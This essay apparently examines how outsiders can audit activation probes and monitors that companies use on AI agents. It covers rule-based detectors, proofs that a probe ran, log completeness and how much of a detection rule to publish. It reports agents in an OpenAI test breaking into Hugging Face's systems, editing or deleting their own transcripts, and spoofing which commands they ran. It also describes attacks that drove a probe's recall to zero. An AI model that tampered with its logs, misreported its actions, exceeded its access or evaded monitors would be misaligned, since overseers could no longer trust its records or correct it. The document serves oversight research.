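Boolean rules over features, such as GAVEL's, avoid rule blindness by construction, because ordinary code computes the verdict from the rule. If the detector has found "create content" and "click" in an exchange, the rule `create content AND click` fires. If the auditor replaces "click" with "payment tools", which the detector has not found, the rule stops firing. If the auditor deletes the rule, nothing fires. Reading the code is therefore enough to settle the third check.

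This moves the difficulty to the second check. A rule for the bank might be `retail account AND balance above the limit`. A probe for "balance above the limit" would have to compare a number in the scenario with a number in the rule, which the probes failed to do. It would be better for ordinary code to extract the balance and compare it with the limit, leaving only the account type to a feature.

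The crossed design can also test labels. An auditor could check a feature labeled "asks someone for information" with four short messages: one that asks for a password, one that explains what makes a good password, one that asks for a delivery date, and one that explains how delivery works. The feature should be active on the first and third messages. If it is active on the first and second, it detects the topic of passwords rather than requests for information. An auditor can test each of GAVEL's 23 elements this way once and reuse the results for every rule that contains them, but must still measure the error rates of the complete rules.

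### Whether the probe is running

Even a good monitor offers no protection while it is switched off. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own account that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running on those agents. That monitoring read text, but a company could just as easily leave out a probe that reads internal states.

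An auditor with access to the servers can inspect their settings. Without that access, an auditor can still send test violations through an ordinary account and see whether the system blocks them. This shows only how the system treats that account, not how it treats agents that the company uses internally.

Either result also goes out of date when the model changes. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI based partly on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) warn that future systems might keep updating their weights between sessions. An auditor who tested a probe on Monday could then say little about the model people used on Friday.

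Cryptography can let an auditor check a probe's score without seeing the weights. The company first publishes a fingerprint, a short string computed from the weights of the model and the probe. If the company later changes the weights, the fingerprint no longer matches. For a given exchange, the company then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that the fingerprinted model and probe gave a certain score but reveals nothing else about them.

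The probe's computation is easy to prove because it needs so little arithmetic. But a proof about the probe alone would be worthless, since the company could feed the probe invented activations. The proof also has to cover the model's computation up to the last layer the probe reads.

Proving cryptographically that a model ran correctly takes far longer than running it. zkLLM, a research system from 2024, took just under 15 minutes to prove that one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model was computed correctly, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. The pass itself takes a fraction of a second. Newer systems may be faster, but the largest current models are also far bigger, so proving every exchange is still impractical.

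Proving a random sample is more realistic. The company could commit to a score for every exchange before the auditor picks which ones it must prove. If the probe had skipped 1% of exchanges, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one skipped exchange. At 15 minutes each, those proofs would take 75 hours. An auditor who can run the model in a secure room could instead recompute the scores at normal speed.

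A third option is to use one of the recent processors that can sign a statement of which software they have loaded. This adds little delay but requires the auditor to trust the chip's maker. None of these methods shows that a high score means phishing.

### Whether the logs are complete

The Hugging Face incident also shows how hard the fifth check can be. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted to a shared message board.

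The agents had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read them. Some learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained such spoofing, all of it on a small scale. A small fraction of the activity was also missing from the data. Because there was so much material, the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

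METR does not seem to have examined activations. Its two main sources contain none, and Henry reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91 pages. METR could not even send prompts to the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not either.

Nobody can store every activation, but investigators can often recreate them by running the transcript through the model again. That requires the original model and an accurate transcript, so a company that wants outsiders to check a probe's scores after an incident has to keep the exact version of the model. It could also record the scores as they are produced, in a log the agents can't access.

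Companies can do more with their own models than outsiders can. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant work into investigating recent incidents, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The Decoder reports that METR has since listed what outside investigators need, including the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. An ordinary interface would not give investigators a model's activations, so they would have to ask for those as well.

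An auditor can check whether a log leaves out ordinary exchanges by sending test exchanges without telling the company, then looking for them in the log. With 300 tests, the auditor would have a 95% chance of noticing if the log omitted 1% of exchanges at random. This method won't detect a company leaving out only certain kinds of exchange unless the tests include those kinds.

### How much of a rule to publish

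If companies publish more about a monitor, they help auditors check it, but they also help people who want to get past it. Security engineers have long argued against relying on secrecy. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system. Secret designs tend to leak, and reviewers can't find mistakes in something they have never seen. As a small example, readers can find the mismatch in GAVEL's formula only because the paper prints both versions.

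Kerckhoffs still expected the key to remain secret. A cipher's key is easy to replace, and knowing the design does not help anyone guess it. A detection rule has no separate key, so someone who knows what evidence it looks for often knows most of what they need to avoid leaving that evidence. A new probe trained on the same examples will probably have similar weaknesses. Makers of antivirus software and spam filters commonly withhold details of their methods for this reason. Even Snort releases one set of rules to paying subscribers 30 days before everyone else, though partly for commercial reasons.

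The evidence on probes supports some secrecy. Henry notes that Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's recall to zero, but only with access to the probe or control over training. Sadhu and colleagues used their probe to choose the best of several answers, which raised the share that followed instructions by 5.2 percentage points over a random choice. The benefit disappeared when they had full access to the probe and optimised text against it.

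These attacks needed the probe's weights, and the policy alone would not have been enough. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the policy, the formula, the labels and the measured error rates, and to show the weights and exact thresholds only to vetted auditors. Attackers would learn what the company forbids, but they mostly know that already.

GAVEL's developers want to share their training texts along with their rules, but whether to publish the texts is a harder question. With an open model, anyone who has the texts can train a close copy of the detector and practise against it. Publishing them is less risky with a closed model, because outsiders can't record the activations they would need. Unfortunately, outsiders can't otherwise test a closed model's probes.

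### What outsiders get now

The European Union has the most formal arrangement. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI must send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model goes on the market. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the report covers evaluations, safeguards and the findings of external evaluators. It must also include five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that outsiders can assess the work.

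TNW links this to *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability and publish the results, methods and limitations. Text samples are useful for checking a text monitor, because a reader can judge the same material. They are much less useful for checking a probe. The AI Office could decide whether an answer was harmful, but it could not work out the probe's score from the samples, and five samples are far too few to estimate an error rate.

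The UK relies on cooperation. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute wants to help the industry develop standards and does not seek to impose requirements on developers. There is little to standardise yet. AISI's December primer describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Taylor and colleagues judge that simple probes are starting to enter production, but that more advanced methods of reading internal states are not mature enough for wide use where safety depends on them.

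Outsiders get the deepest access through voluntary agreements. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic has since published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents.

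Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

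Access of this kind could cover all five checks if it extends to the probes and the servers that run them. The public would still depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. That assessment was about the speed of AI research, but a company could make a similar argument for withholding a probe's details.

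In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose six claims for evaluators to check about the monitors that companies use on their own agents. The first three are that the monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect an agent running out of control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. Checking the first claim would have exposed the gap at OpenAI in July. The post comes from Apollo Research, which has announced a pilot with OpenAI.

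Some checks might be possible with less access. Redwood Research suggests that an evaluator could verify certain facts about models' architecture without seeing it, through interviews with employees and a way for them to report false statements. The same approach could reveal that a company had switched a probe off or raised its threshold, but not that the probe's label was wrong, because the employees might not know that.

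Outsiders who have no agreement with a closed model's developer can run a smaller open model on the text the closed model receives and produces, and read the smaller model's activations, as Henry proposes. This is a reasonable way to screen the text, but it doesn't directly reveal anything about the closed model's internal state. Outsiders can check much more on open models, because anyone with enough computing power can record the activations and test a published probe on them. Few people have enough for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.
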